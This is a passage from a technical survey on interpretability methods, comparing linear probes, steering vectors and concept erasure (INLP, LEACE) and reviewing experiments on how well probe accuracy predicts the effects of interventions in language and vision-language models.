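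Wang and colleagues found a similar gap during training. In two Pythia models, they measured the share of the training loss's squared gradient that lay in a probe's directions, relative to a control probe. For several linguistic properties, this share peaked and then fell, while the probe's score rose and then levelled off. The property remained readable even after the loss had become less sensitive to the directions that encoded it.

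A more direct test is to remove the direction and measure the change in the answer. With $v$ scaled to length 1, removal computes

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

which sets the component along $v$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with other ablations, zero may be a value that no photograph produces. Replacing $h$ in the bracket with its deviation from the average hidden state sets the component to its average instead.

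Steering adds the direction instead:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value suppresses the concept. Removal tests whether the answer depends on what is already present along $v$, while steering tests whether adding more of it would change the answer. In a nonlinear model the two results can differ, for the same reason that the effect of $Z$ in the cup example was 10 in one direction and 6 in the other.

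### A perfect probe with no effect

A small example shows how far apart detection and influence can be. Let $c$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $n$ be random noise with mean zero, and let the hidden state have two coordinates:

$$h_1 = c, \qquad h_2 = c + n, \qquad y = h_2$$

The output $y$ depends only on the second coordinate. The best probe uses only the first, which gives $c$ without noise, so its direction is $(1, 0)$ and it is never wrong. Removing this direction sets $h_1$ to zero, but neither removing it nor steering along it changes $y$. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) calls such a direction causally inert, meaning that the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the hidden state) maps it to zero.

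The difference of averages is $(1, 1)$, since both coordinates are higher by 1 on average when $c = 1$. Adding $a$ times this vector raises $y$ by $a$.

The two directions are related by a standard formula for the best linear predictor, up to a scale factor:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14+\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

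The inverse covariance downweights noisy coordinates, which is right for prediction. The model, however, may rely on a noisy coordinate, and nothing in the probe's training would reveal it. (A logistic probe follows a somewhat different formula, but it would also choose $h_1$ here.)

The difference of averages also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the two classes. If most of the photographs with cups show kitchens, steering along $\delta$ also moves the hidden state towards kitchens.

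The two directions also differ when features overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. In the earlier example of superposition, the directions for cups and dogs had a dot product of 0.3. A probe can read cups without interference from dogs if its weight vector is perpendicular to the dog direction, but that vector then no longer points along the cup direction. Adding it to the hidden state would lower the dog reading by 0.3 for every 1 it added to the cup reading.

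### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out the relation between reading and steering at a language model's last layer. There, the probability of each next word $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$, where $\lambda$ is the final hidden state and $\gamma(y)$ is a learned vector for the word. The logit of "queen" minus that of "king" is therefore

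$$\lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

The difference between the word vectors for "queen" and "king", which has direction $\bar\gamma_W$, works as a probe for gender. Adding a vector $u$ to $\lambda$ changes the logit difference between the two words by $u\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$. To change gender without changing capitalisation, for example, $u$ must be perpendicular to the difference between the word vectors for "King" and "king". In general, a steering vector that changes only one concept is perpendicular to the probe vectors of all concepts that can vary independently of that concept.

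Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one under which the reading vectors of independently variable concepts are perpendicular to each other. With the further assumption that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at a simple conversion from reading to steering:

$$u = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W$$

The formula resembles the one for the probe, but it uses the covariance of the word vectors instead of the hidden states. In the two-coordinate example, $\delta = \Sigma w$ converts the probe to the difference of averages by multiplying by a covariance, whereas Park and colleagues multiply by an inverse covariance. The two conversions agree only if the covariance of the hidden states is proportional to the inverse covariance of the word vectors, which training does not guarantee. Park and colleagues also had to pick one inner product from a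 family that satisfies their conditions, and they say they have no principle for choosing it.

In tests on LLaMA-2 7B, steering towards "female" made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". For the prompt "Long live the", a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. Only the output step follows the last hidden state, and its effect on the logits is linear, so these results are less surprising than they look. As further evidence, most pairs of unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, reports that this pattern occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not.

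For a causal graph, the larger gap is that the theory doesn't cover intermediate layers. A follow-up paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), proves that a method built on linear probes changes a target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible, but this result is also for representations that feed directly into a softmax.

### From probes to a graph

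To build a graph from probes, a researcher makes each node the score of one concept at one layer. Each node then needs a vector $w$ for reading the concept and a vector $v$ for changing it, and the examples above show why these should not automatically be the same. The edge from concept $A$ at layer $\ell$ to concept $B$ at a later layer $m$ is the average change in the score of $B$ after a shift along the direction of $A$:

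$$E_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,w_B\cdot h_m(h_\ell + a\,v_A) - w_B\cdot h_m(h_\ell)\,\right]$$

Here $h_m(\cdot)$ is the hidden state that the layers between $\ell$ and $m$ compute from their input. Torop and colleagues use a version of this measure, called the inner-product response, for attention heads. They steer one head, record the change in a later head's concept score, and divide the average change by the standard deviation of that score in normal runs. The division makes edges into different heads comparable.

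For small shifts, a linear estimate can replace the steered run:

$$E_{A\to B} \approx a\,w_B^\top J\,v_A, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_m}{\partial h_\ell}$$

How much computation this saves depends on the graph. With 20 concepts in each of 34 layers, there are 680 nodes, and steering needs about 680 runs per prompt, one for each node. A backward pass from one node estimates all the edges into it, so a complete graph also needs about 680 backward passes. The saving is large if the researcher cares about only a few receiving nodes, such as the answer. Researchers can also compute $J$ once, averaged over many inputs, which is the method *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies. In Gemma-3-4B, this takes up to 2,560 backward passes per prompt for each receiving layer, one for each coordinate, but each new concept then requires only a matrix multiplication.

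The cheapest estimate is a regression of one score on the other, with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)/\mathrm{Var}(s_A)$. It uses only stored activations and involves no intervention, so a common cause can produce an edge by itself. Suppose half of the photographs contain a cup, $s_A = c$, and the later score is

$$s_B = c' + \mathrm{ReLU}(s_A - 1.5)$$

where $c'$ is a second copy of $c$ that a shift along $v_A$ does not touch.

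| Estimate | Strength of the edge per unit of $A$ |
|---|---|
| Steering with $a = 2$ | 0.5 |
| Jacobian | 0 |
| Regression | 1 |

The regression reflects only the common cause, which makes the two scores rise and fall together. The Jacobian is zero because $s_A$ never reaches 1.5 on a real photograph. Steering finds an effect by pushing $s_A$ to 2 and 3, values that no photograph produces. The Jacobian therefore explains the model's normal behaviour better here. It works less well where a component is saturated, as with the earlier attention head that gives one position a weight of 0.99.

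Part of an edge can also come from overlap between the vectors without any computation by the model. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, $J$ is the identity matrix plus a term for what the layers contribute, and so

$$w_B^\top J v_A = w_B\cdot v_A + w_B^\top (J - I)\,v_A$$

If the researcher uses the dog direction itself to compute the dog score, a shift of 1 along the cup direction raises that score by 0.3 even if the intervening layers do nothing. Reporting the first term separately would show how much of the edge arises this way. The remainder is still a total effect, which may pass through other nodes of the graph.

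### Edges that contradict the probe

Adding a direction that detects a concept well sometimes suppresses that concept. Torop and colleagues found such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. These vectors were differences of averages within single heads, so choosing $\delta$ over $w$ does not prevent the problem.

For example, suppose two heads both carry the concept, so $h_1 = h_2 = c$, and the output is $y = 2h_2 - h_1$. On normal inputs $y = c$ and each head detects the concept perfectly, but raising $h_1$ alone lowers $y$.

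The edges between heads helped identify these vectors. When Torop and colleagues steered with an ordinary vector, concept scores tended to rise in later heads that detected the concept well. With an inverted vector, the scores tended to fall, and they did so before the model had written anything. Using this pattern to decide when to flip a vector's sign improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. Torop and colleagues treat the pattern as a symptom of the inverted effect, not its explanation.

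Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analyse the last edge of such a graph, from a concept direction to the output. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. To first order, a shift $v$ changes this probability by

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where $J$ now leads from the hidden state to the logits, $r$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for others, and the standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability $p$. The first factor, capacity, is how much the shift changes the logits at all. The second, responsiveness, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ if the concept's words have total probability $P$. It is 0.5 at $P = 0.5$ but only about 0.1 at $P = 0.01$, so the same shift does little when the prompt makes the concept unlikely. The third, alignment, is whether the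 shift favours the right words.

The tests covered 50 concepts in four text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect. Differences of averages had 26.4% more capacity than probe directions, as expected from the formula with the inverse covariance. The output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions in a typical hidden state, and these varied with the prompt. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A graph with one fixed direction per concept therefore averages over large differences between contexts.

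Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. These "causal probes" improved steering by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. They often did about as well as the difference of averages, which has the same defect as the original probes to a lesser degree. Much of the gain therefore comes from repairing that defect.

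Another way to narrow the gap is to probe for what the model is about to do instead of a property of its input. In the two-coordinate example, a probe trained to predict $y$ would find $(0, 1)$, and steering along it would work. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for an exact probe, but leaves open what happens when the probe has errors. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise attributes agreement between probing and steering to how closely the labels match the statistics of the model's answers.

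### Erasing a concept

Removing a single direction can leave other copies of a concept in place, as the two-coordinate example shows. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to remove everything that a linear probe could use and then measures how much the model's performance drops. They found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information it detects.

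The usual removal method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a probe, projects the hidden states to remove the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing. Each round also removes anything else the model encodes along that direction.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. For a concept with two values it computes

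$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state. The probe measures how much of the concept is present, and the correction runs along the difference of averages. Of all linear corrections that make the class averages equal, this one changes the hidden states least on average.

| Method | Hidden state afterwards | Output $y$ |
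|---|---|---|
| None | $(c,\ c+n)$ | $c+n$ |
| Remove the probe's direction | $(0,\ c+n)$ | $c+n$ |
| Remove the difference of averages | $(-\tfrac{n}{2},\ \tfrac{n}{2})$ | $\tfrac{n}{2}$ |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | $0$ |
| LEACE | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12+n)$ | $\tfrac12+n$ |

In this example, only LEACE removes the concept and leaves the noise intact. If $n$ were information about something else, such as the colour of the table, INLP would destroy it, and a researcher would wrongly count that damage as an effect of the concept.

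LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can predict the erased concept with a lower loss than a probe that ignores the hidden state, but a nonlinear layer may still recover the concept. Suppose a coordinate $h$ is 0 when there is no cup, and is 1 or −1 equally often when there is one. Its average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, yet $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ is 1 when there is a cup and 0 when there isn't. Erasing the concept at one position also leaves it at others. If a researcher erases "cup" from the last position after layer 15, attention in layer 16 can copy it back from the image tokens or the question. An unchanged answer after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

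### Testing the interventions

An edge in the graph can be trusted only as far as the intervention used to estimate it, which should set one variable and leave the others unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measured how well interventions met both requirements in BERT, a text-only model from 2018. BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [...] the door". The target concept was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the concept to leave unchanged was the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys".

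Separate validation probes for the two concepts, trained on data that the interventions had not used, measure the effects of each intervention. Completeness is how close the validation probe's prediction for the target concept is to the intended prediction. An intervention that switches singular to plural should make the probe predict plural with probability 1, and one that removes the concept should make it predict singular and plural with probability 0.5 each. Selectivity is how little the prediction for the other concept changes. Both range from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean. The table gives the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

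| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear, switches the value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear, switches the value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear, switches the value) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (nonlinear, switches the value) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (linear, removes the concept) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear, removes the concept) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

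INLP's completeness of 0.33 is what would result if the validation probe still gave about 83% probability to one of the two values. AlterRep uses the same trained classifiers as INLP but moves the hidden state to the other side of their boundaries, and its completeness is perfect. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is removal itself. No English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the validation probe was never trained on a state like the one removal produces, and its predictions there may mean little. For images, removing an object such as a cup is less of a problem because many photographs contain no cup, but removing a cup's colour is still a problem because every cup has one.

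The more reliable interventions also changed BERT's answers more. BERT's initial accuracy was 98.62%, but at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong verb form almost every time. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

An intervention can get a high reliability score without changing the copy of a concept that the model uses. In the two-coordinate example, suppose a researcher replaces $h_1$ with $1 - c$ and changes nothing else. Because the validation probe also reads $h_1$, completeness and selectivity would both be 1. The model's output would stay the same, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on the concept. The same caution applies to *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), which reports perfect completeness for a newer method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and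 Pythia-70M.

### How flexible a probe should be

The layer-by-layer results bear on an older dispute over whether probes should be linear. Davies and Khakzar set out the main arguments. A linear probe is too simple to do much computation of its own, so its success reflects the hidden states. The case for a nonlinear probe is that the network is itself nonlinear, so a probe with a similar architecture should better capture the information that later layers can use. But with enough training data, a flexible probe can memorise almost any assignment of labels, whatever the model represents. Their extreme example is a captioning system in which a language model learns to describe pictures using the output of a frozen image encoder. One could regard the whole language model as a probe of the encoder, but much of the captioning skill clearly comes from the language model itself.

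Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word type a random label, so that "cup" might always be a 3 and "table" always a 1, and trains a second probe of the same kind on these labels. If the real probe reaches 95% accuracy and the control probe 80%, only 15 points reflect more than memorised words. Wang and colleagues call this difference selectivity, but Canby and colleagues use that word for a different measure. Image tokens have no word types, so a control task for them would need a substitute, such as object categories with random labels.

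A nonlinear probe can also guide an intervention, which moves the hidden state along the gradient of the probe's prediction. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the hidden states of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and nonlinear probes were consistently more accurate than linear ones. They then edited the hidden states to move a probe's predictions closer to the true coordinates. This made it easier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer, while edits in the opposite direction made it harder. The improvement shows that later layers can pass on the location, but not how much the unedited model relied on it, because the edit supplied the correct coordinates.

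## How well probes predict the effects of interventions

A probe saves work only if its accuracy helps a researcher predict which interventions will change the answer. Most evidence on this so far comes from text-only models. Of the four multimodal studies discussed here, only two measured both what a probe could decode and what an intervention did.

### Layer roles from probes alone

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained linear probes at each layer to recognise fine-grained categories, such as dog breeds, using one fixed question. They then changed the question's wording, its meaning or the required answer format, and tested how well the probes still worked at each layer. They concluded that in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL, early layers perform visual grounding, middle layers combine the image with the question, and final layers prepare the answer.

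Changing the question is an intervention, so the method can show that the question affects the hidden states from some layer onwards. This does not show that those hidden states affect the answer, because a probe can decode the breed from information that later layers do not use. A probe can also fail when no information has been lost, for instance if new wording shifts every hidden state by the same amount along the probe's weight vector. The three roles are therefore hypotheses, and testing them would require overwriting hidden states in each group of layers.

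### Overwriting what a probe can read

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B. They generated simple diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows and asked questions about 11 properties, such as the shape of node A or the direction of the edge between A and B.

In pilot runs, some probes reached near-perfect accuracy by outputting whatever colour was in an image patch, whether or not it belonged to node A. The researchers therefore added an equal number of diagrams in which the node or edge was missing, and trained the probes to classify it as absent. They also tested the probes on node layouts that had not appeared in training.

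They selected every image position where a probe did better than chance and replaced the hidden state there with the average over all test images and positions. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen positions. The table shows the model's accuracy with the selected positions replaced minus its accuracy with the random ones replaced, in points. A negative number means accuracy was lower with the selected positions replaced.

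| Property | Encoder, layer 14 | Encoder, layer 27 | Language model, layer 0 | Language model, layer 18 | Language model, layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of node A | −46.7 | −55.7 | −52.0 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
| Number of edges into A | −24.0 | −17.5 | −19.7 | −3.9 | 0.0 |
| Colour of edge AB | −4.8 | −32.9 | −28.8 | −30.7 | 0.0 |
| Existence of edge AB | −0.8 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Direction of edge AB | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

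The experiment was repeated on flowcharts, where the model named node colours correctly 95.3% of the time. Replacing the selected positions in layer 14 of the encoder lowered accuracy by 76.8 points more than replacing random ones.

Probing and intervention disagree most clearly in the row for shape. Probe accuracy at the image positions hardly changed from the first layer of the language model to the last, but the effect of overwriting those positions fell from 52 points to zero. This fits the earlier finding that information moves from image positions to text positions. Probes can still decode shape from the image positions after the model has stopped using it there, so a graph built from probes alone would keep an arrow from the image positions in layer 35 to the answer.

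Edge direction barely responded to the intervention, and Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to the model's accuracy, which was only 53.9% where guessing gives 50%. Even complete removal of the signal could therefore lower accuracy by only about 4 points before it reached chance. That makes the intervention uninformative, but the low accuracy is informative in its own right. The test set has equal numbers of forward (F) and backward (B) edges. If the model always gives one of the two answers, then

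$$P(\text{says forward} \mid F) - P(\text{says forward} \mid B) = 2 \times 0.539 - 1 = 0.078$$

Reversing the edge changes the probability of the answer "forward" by only about 8 percentage points, so very little of any information the hidden states contain about direction affects this answer. Measuring the difference between the two answers' logits could have made the intervention more informative, because that difference can shift without changing which answer is more likely.

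Overwriting the positions that the probes selected for the existence of an edge lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The model had answered that question correctly 81.2% of the time, about 31 points above chance, so a floor effect cannot explain the small drop. The model must get the information from somewhere, and the probes did not find the positions that mattered. Probes for edge properties stayed near chance throughout the encoder, perhaps because the information is nonlinear or spread over several positions. But the probes for edge colour were also weak there, and overwriting the positions they selected lowered accuracy by 32.9 points, so probe accuracy did not predict the size of the effect.

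The random-position control does not rule out that the intervention works simply by erasing the node in question. For properties of node A, the selected positions cluster around node A, while most random positions are probably background. Erasing node A would lower accuracy on any question about it, whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe found. Overwriting an equal number of positions around node C would be a stricter control. The random-position control is also weaker when a probe beats chance at almost every position. The probe for the number of edges did so at every position in most layers, so the selected and random sets were identical there and the difference in effect was necessarily zero.

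The weakest signals also warrant caution. Yoshida and colleagues report that probes were only slightly better than chance at detecting whether a path of several edges existed. Each accuracy was measured on about 200 diagrams, so its standard error is about 3.5 points, and with many layers and positions tested, some accuracies would exceed 50% by luck.

### Steering six models with differences of averages

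Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered models without training any classifiers. For each concept, they used 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token. They then added this vector, without rescaling it, to one layer while the model described a different picture. GPT-4o judged whether the concept appeared in the new description. When they added "fish" to a photograph of fruit, for example, the model described a glass that seemed to contain a fish.

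The experiments used six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Peak success is the success rate in the best layer.

| Concept | Images without the concept | What the model had to describe | Average peak success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Same picture with the object removed | The image | 0.587 | 0.395–0.647 |
| Visual style | Same picture in its original style | Its style | 0.257 | 0.118–0.562 |
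| Emotion | Pictures expressing contentment | Its emotional atmosphere | 0.754 | 0.556–0.900 |
| Abstract concept | Pictures of the opposite concept | Its deep meaning | 0.253 | 0.160–0.360 |

Deng and colleagues infer that models represent emotions, but not abstract concepts, in well-separated subspaces. The comparison is confounded because each kind of concept was tested with a different request. A request to describe the emotional atmosphere already makes emotion words likely, and in Shafran and Geva's analysis the same shift has a larger effect when the concept's words are already fairly probable. The vectors also differ in quality, because removing an object leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, while a photograph of a battlefield and one of a dove differ in many ways besides "peace". Using the same request for all four kinds of concept would remove at least the first problem.

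They also conclude that entities are localised in a few layers and abstract concepts are spread across many. Their measure of spread is one minus the Gini coefficient, so it is near 1 if every layer has the same effect and near 0 if a few layers account for all of it. When they computed it from success rates, it averaged 0.071 for entities and 0.429 for abstract concepts. When they computed it from changes in logits, the values were 0.932 and 0.942, so whether entities look localised depends on the outcome measured.

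In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the best layer for an entity was often around 19 or 33. A vector added at layer 33 acts on the logits almost directly, so success there provides little evidence about how the rest of the model uses the concept.

#### The linearity assumption

The case for using differences of averages rests on a theorem from Nora Belrose. Suppose a later part of the model reads the concept with a linear score $w\cdot h + b$, and this score predicts the concept better than a constant would. Then, for the usual loss functions,

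$$w\cdot\delta > 0$$

where $\delta$ is the difference of averages. Adding $\delta$ therefore raises every such score, and no other direction has this guarantee when $w$ is unknown.

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect on one linear score, but not the effect's size or how later nonlinear layers transform it. It also doesn't apply to a component that responds to the vector but doesn't predict the concept well by itself, which is how the inverted vectors from Torop and colleagues can exist.

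Deng and colleagues divided the logit change from steering by the change that the concept causes when it appears in the image. The ratio was between 0.78 and 0.98. This shows that the effect of steering is about the right size on average, but two different mechanisms could produce the same change in a logit. The study does not report a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would also have helped.

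#### Extreme logit boosts

Some of the reported effects are enormous, up to $5.2\times10^{21}$ for entities in Gemma-3-4B. The measure, called logit boost, is

$$\text{boost} = \frac{e^{\text{steered logit}}}{e^{\text{original logit}}}$$

The largest value thus corresponds to a rise of about 50 in the logit. This is still large, but the measure ignores the other tokens' logits. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so if every logit rose by 50, the boost would be the same but no probability would change.

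If a word starts with a probability of one in a trillion and its logit rises by 50 while all the others stay the same, the model becomes almost certain to produce it. Yet the peak success rate for entities in Gemma-3-4B was only 59.6%. Perhaps the competing logits rose too, a few inputs dominated the average, or the highest boost and the highest success occurred in different layers. For abstract concepts in the same model, the best boost in any layer was $9.2\times10^{-5}$, a fall of about 9 in the logit, but steering still succeeded 30% of the time. In a separate test, a blank white picture gave the highest boost but the lowest success rate. Logit boost is therefore a poor measure of an edge to the model's answer, and the word's log-probability would be better.

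#### Compensation after reverse steering

Subtracting an entity's vector, especially in deeper layers, made the model mention the object less often. At the same time, the boost for the object's name rose to between $10^6$ and $10^8$, or 14 to 18 in the logit. Deng and colleagues propose that the model detects the conflict with the picture and compensates by attending more strongly to the image. They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism from the steering results and did not observe it.

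The self-repair experiments showed that compensation occurs in language models, but the evidence for it here is weak. If a word becomes less likely while its logit rises by 14, competing logits must have risen even more. Subtracting a large vector may have raised many logits at once, without any compensation. The proposed explanation also refers to cross-attention layers, which models built like Gemma-3-4B don't have. Attention knockout could test whether compensation causes the logit to rise. If it does, blocking attention to the image after the subtraction should eliminate the rise.

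#### Describing without solving

In another experiment, the steering vector was computed from geometry problems with and without helpful extra lines. Adding it raised the logits of words such as "parallel" but not of words such as "connect", and the best-performing model's accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. A direction can affect one output and have almost no effect on another, so a graph has to state which output its edges lead to.

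### One direction in text-only reasoning

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether multimodal models use visual representations when there is no picture. This is a different team from the one behind the attention-knockout study. In ten models from six families, they computed the difference between the average representations of text and image tokens, then removed that direction while the model solved text-only problems.

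The main result comes from Chameleon-7B, which uses a single token vocabulary for images and text. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation questions, which ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start. It raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6 points. The researchers measure selectivity as the difference between the two changes, which is 33.2 points here.

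Navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that answered at random would get about half right. Chameleon-7B got only 42.0% right before the intervention and about 14% after it. A loss of spatial reasoning can't fully explain a score so far below chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes partly reflect a shift in the answers the model gives, and they rely more on other tests.

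The best of these uses questions with four answer choices about what someone would see from another position. After the intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easy version and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the hard one, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model still gave a complete answer almost every time. Removing random directions instead changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

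#### Random and energy-matched controls

Removing any direction might do some damage, so the basic control removes a random direction of length 1. In Chameleon-7B, none of 101 random directions matched the effect of removing the direction between text and images. But this control can be too weak. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096, or 0.024%, of a hidden state's squared length (its "energy"). The direction between text and images contained 0.13% at layer 5, so removing it changed the hidden state more.

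The energy-matched control corrects for this by rescaling each random removal so that, at every token, it subtracts a vector of the same length as the real intervention does. Removing the real direction in layers 0 to 7 of Chameleon-7B gave a selectivity of 15.2 points, while removing 20 matched random directions gave an average of −1.9 with a standard deviation of 3.6. None of the 20 reached the real value, so the effect depends on the direction removed, not only on the amount.

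The paper describes this control only for the two Chameleon models, although BAGEL needs it more. BAGEL uses separate encoders for understanding and generating images. The direction computed from its generation pathway contains 47% to 58% of the energy in the late layers, roughly 2,000 times as much as a random direction. Removing half of that component gave a selectivity of 16.8 points, which none of 22 ordinary random directions matched. The intervention also harmed other tasks. In one experiment, it lowered the navigation score from 58.0% to 3.6% and the average score on the control tasks from 77.6% to 44.0%.

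In Chameleon-7B, a comparison with random directions also helped the researchers avoid wrongly concluding that they had restored missing information. They removed the direction at layer 5 and added it back at layer 6, which recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost in that run. Adding random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so much of the recovery may have little to do with what the direction represents.

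#### Readable but not selective

BAGEL's understanding pathway appears to be an extreme case of probes failing to predict the effects of interventions. A probe on the full hidden state was at least 99.9% accurate in every layer, yet removing the direction between text and images had no significant selective effect. The researchers also removed subspaces of up to 32 dimensions. Removing 16 dimensions lowered scores on spatial tasks by 19.7 points, but lowered scores on control tasks more, by 32.3 points.

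The 99.9% accuracy is little evidence of spatial information, because that probe only had to tell navigation prompts from Boolean ones, which it could do from words such as "left" and "true". Zhang and colleagues therefore trained other probes on navigation prompts alone, to predict whether the endpoint lay ahead of or behind the start. Accuracy in BAGEL was 82.5%, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. In most of the other models, this probe did best at layer 0, before much computation, so its accuracy may partly reflect how often each direction word appears.

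The intervention also didn't remove the direction that this better probe had learned. The subspaces came from differences between text and image representations, while the probe learned its direction from navigation prompts, so the negative result doesn't show whether BAGEL uses that direction. In Chameleon-30B, the researchers removed a probe's own direction, and the damage was unselective. They think this probe had learned the prompts' template instead of their spatial content.

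Probing and removal were compared along the same direction in Chameleon, BAGEL and Qwen. All three probes distinguish navigation prompts from Boolean prompts. Selectivity compares the same two tasks for Chameleon and, in the main comparison, for BAGEL. For Qwen, it compares questions about coloured objects with questions about chains of truthful and lying speakers.

| Model | Probe accuracy along the direction | Selectivity of removal |
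|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | 1.000 | +33.2 points |
| BAGEL, understanding pathway, late layers | up to 0.736 | −7.3 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | 0.540 | +77.7 points |

Probe accuracy does not predict the order of the three effects. Qwen's direction identified the task less accurately than random directions, which averaged 0.825, but removing it lowered accuracy on coloured objects by 75.7 points. Even in Chameleon, where probing and intervention agree, the probe was accurate over a much wider range of layers than the range where the intervention was effective. Probes worked well in layers 0 to 4, but removing the direction in any single one of those layers lowered accuracy by at most 6 points.

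#### Three diagnostics

Zhang and colleagues propose three properties to explain such mismatches. Concentration is the average share of energy along a direction $a$ of length 1:

$$c(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(h\cdot a)^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right]$$

A high concentration may come from an offset that is the same for every input. Subtracting the average hidden state removes this offset and lowers BAGEL's concentration from 47–58% to 0.4–3.2%. Chameleon's direction has a concentration of only 0.14% at layer 5, but removing it is more selective, so a large effect does not require a high concentration.

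Alignment is the absolute cosine similarity between the direction that best reads a property and the direction that the model uses. It describes the problem exactly, but computing it requires already knowing the direction that the model uses. The researchers instead compare the difference of averages with the direction of greatest variation in the text–image differences. This is only a rough substitute, because the direction of greatest variation isn't necessarily the one that the model uses. The similarity is above 0.85 at almost every late layer they analysed in BAGEL's understanding pathway, where removal was not selective, and averages 0.42 in the generation pathway, where removal was selective.

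The semantic location is the contrast and layer that reveal the effect. To find it, the researchers test candidates and keep the one with the most selective effect, provided it also passes the random-direction test. In Chameleon-30B, seven methods based on differences between text and images failed to find a semantic location. An eighth method passed real photographs through the model's own image tokenizer, and the resulting intervention lowered navigation accuracy by 33.6 points while changing Boolean accuracy by only 0.4. A null result for one estimate of a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the distinction.

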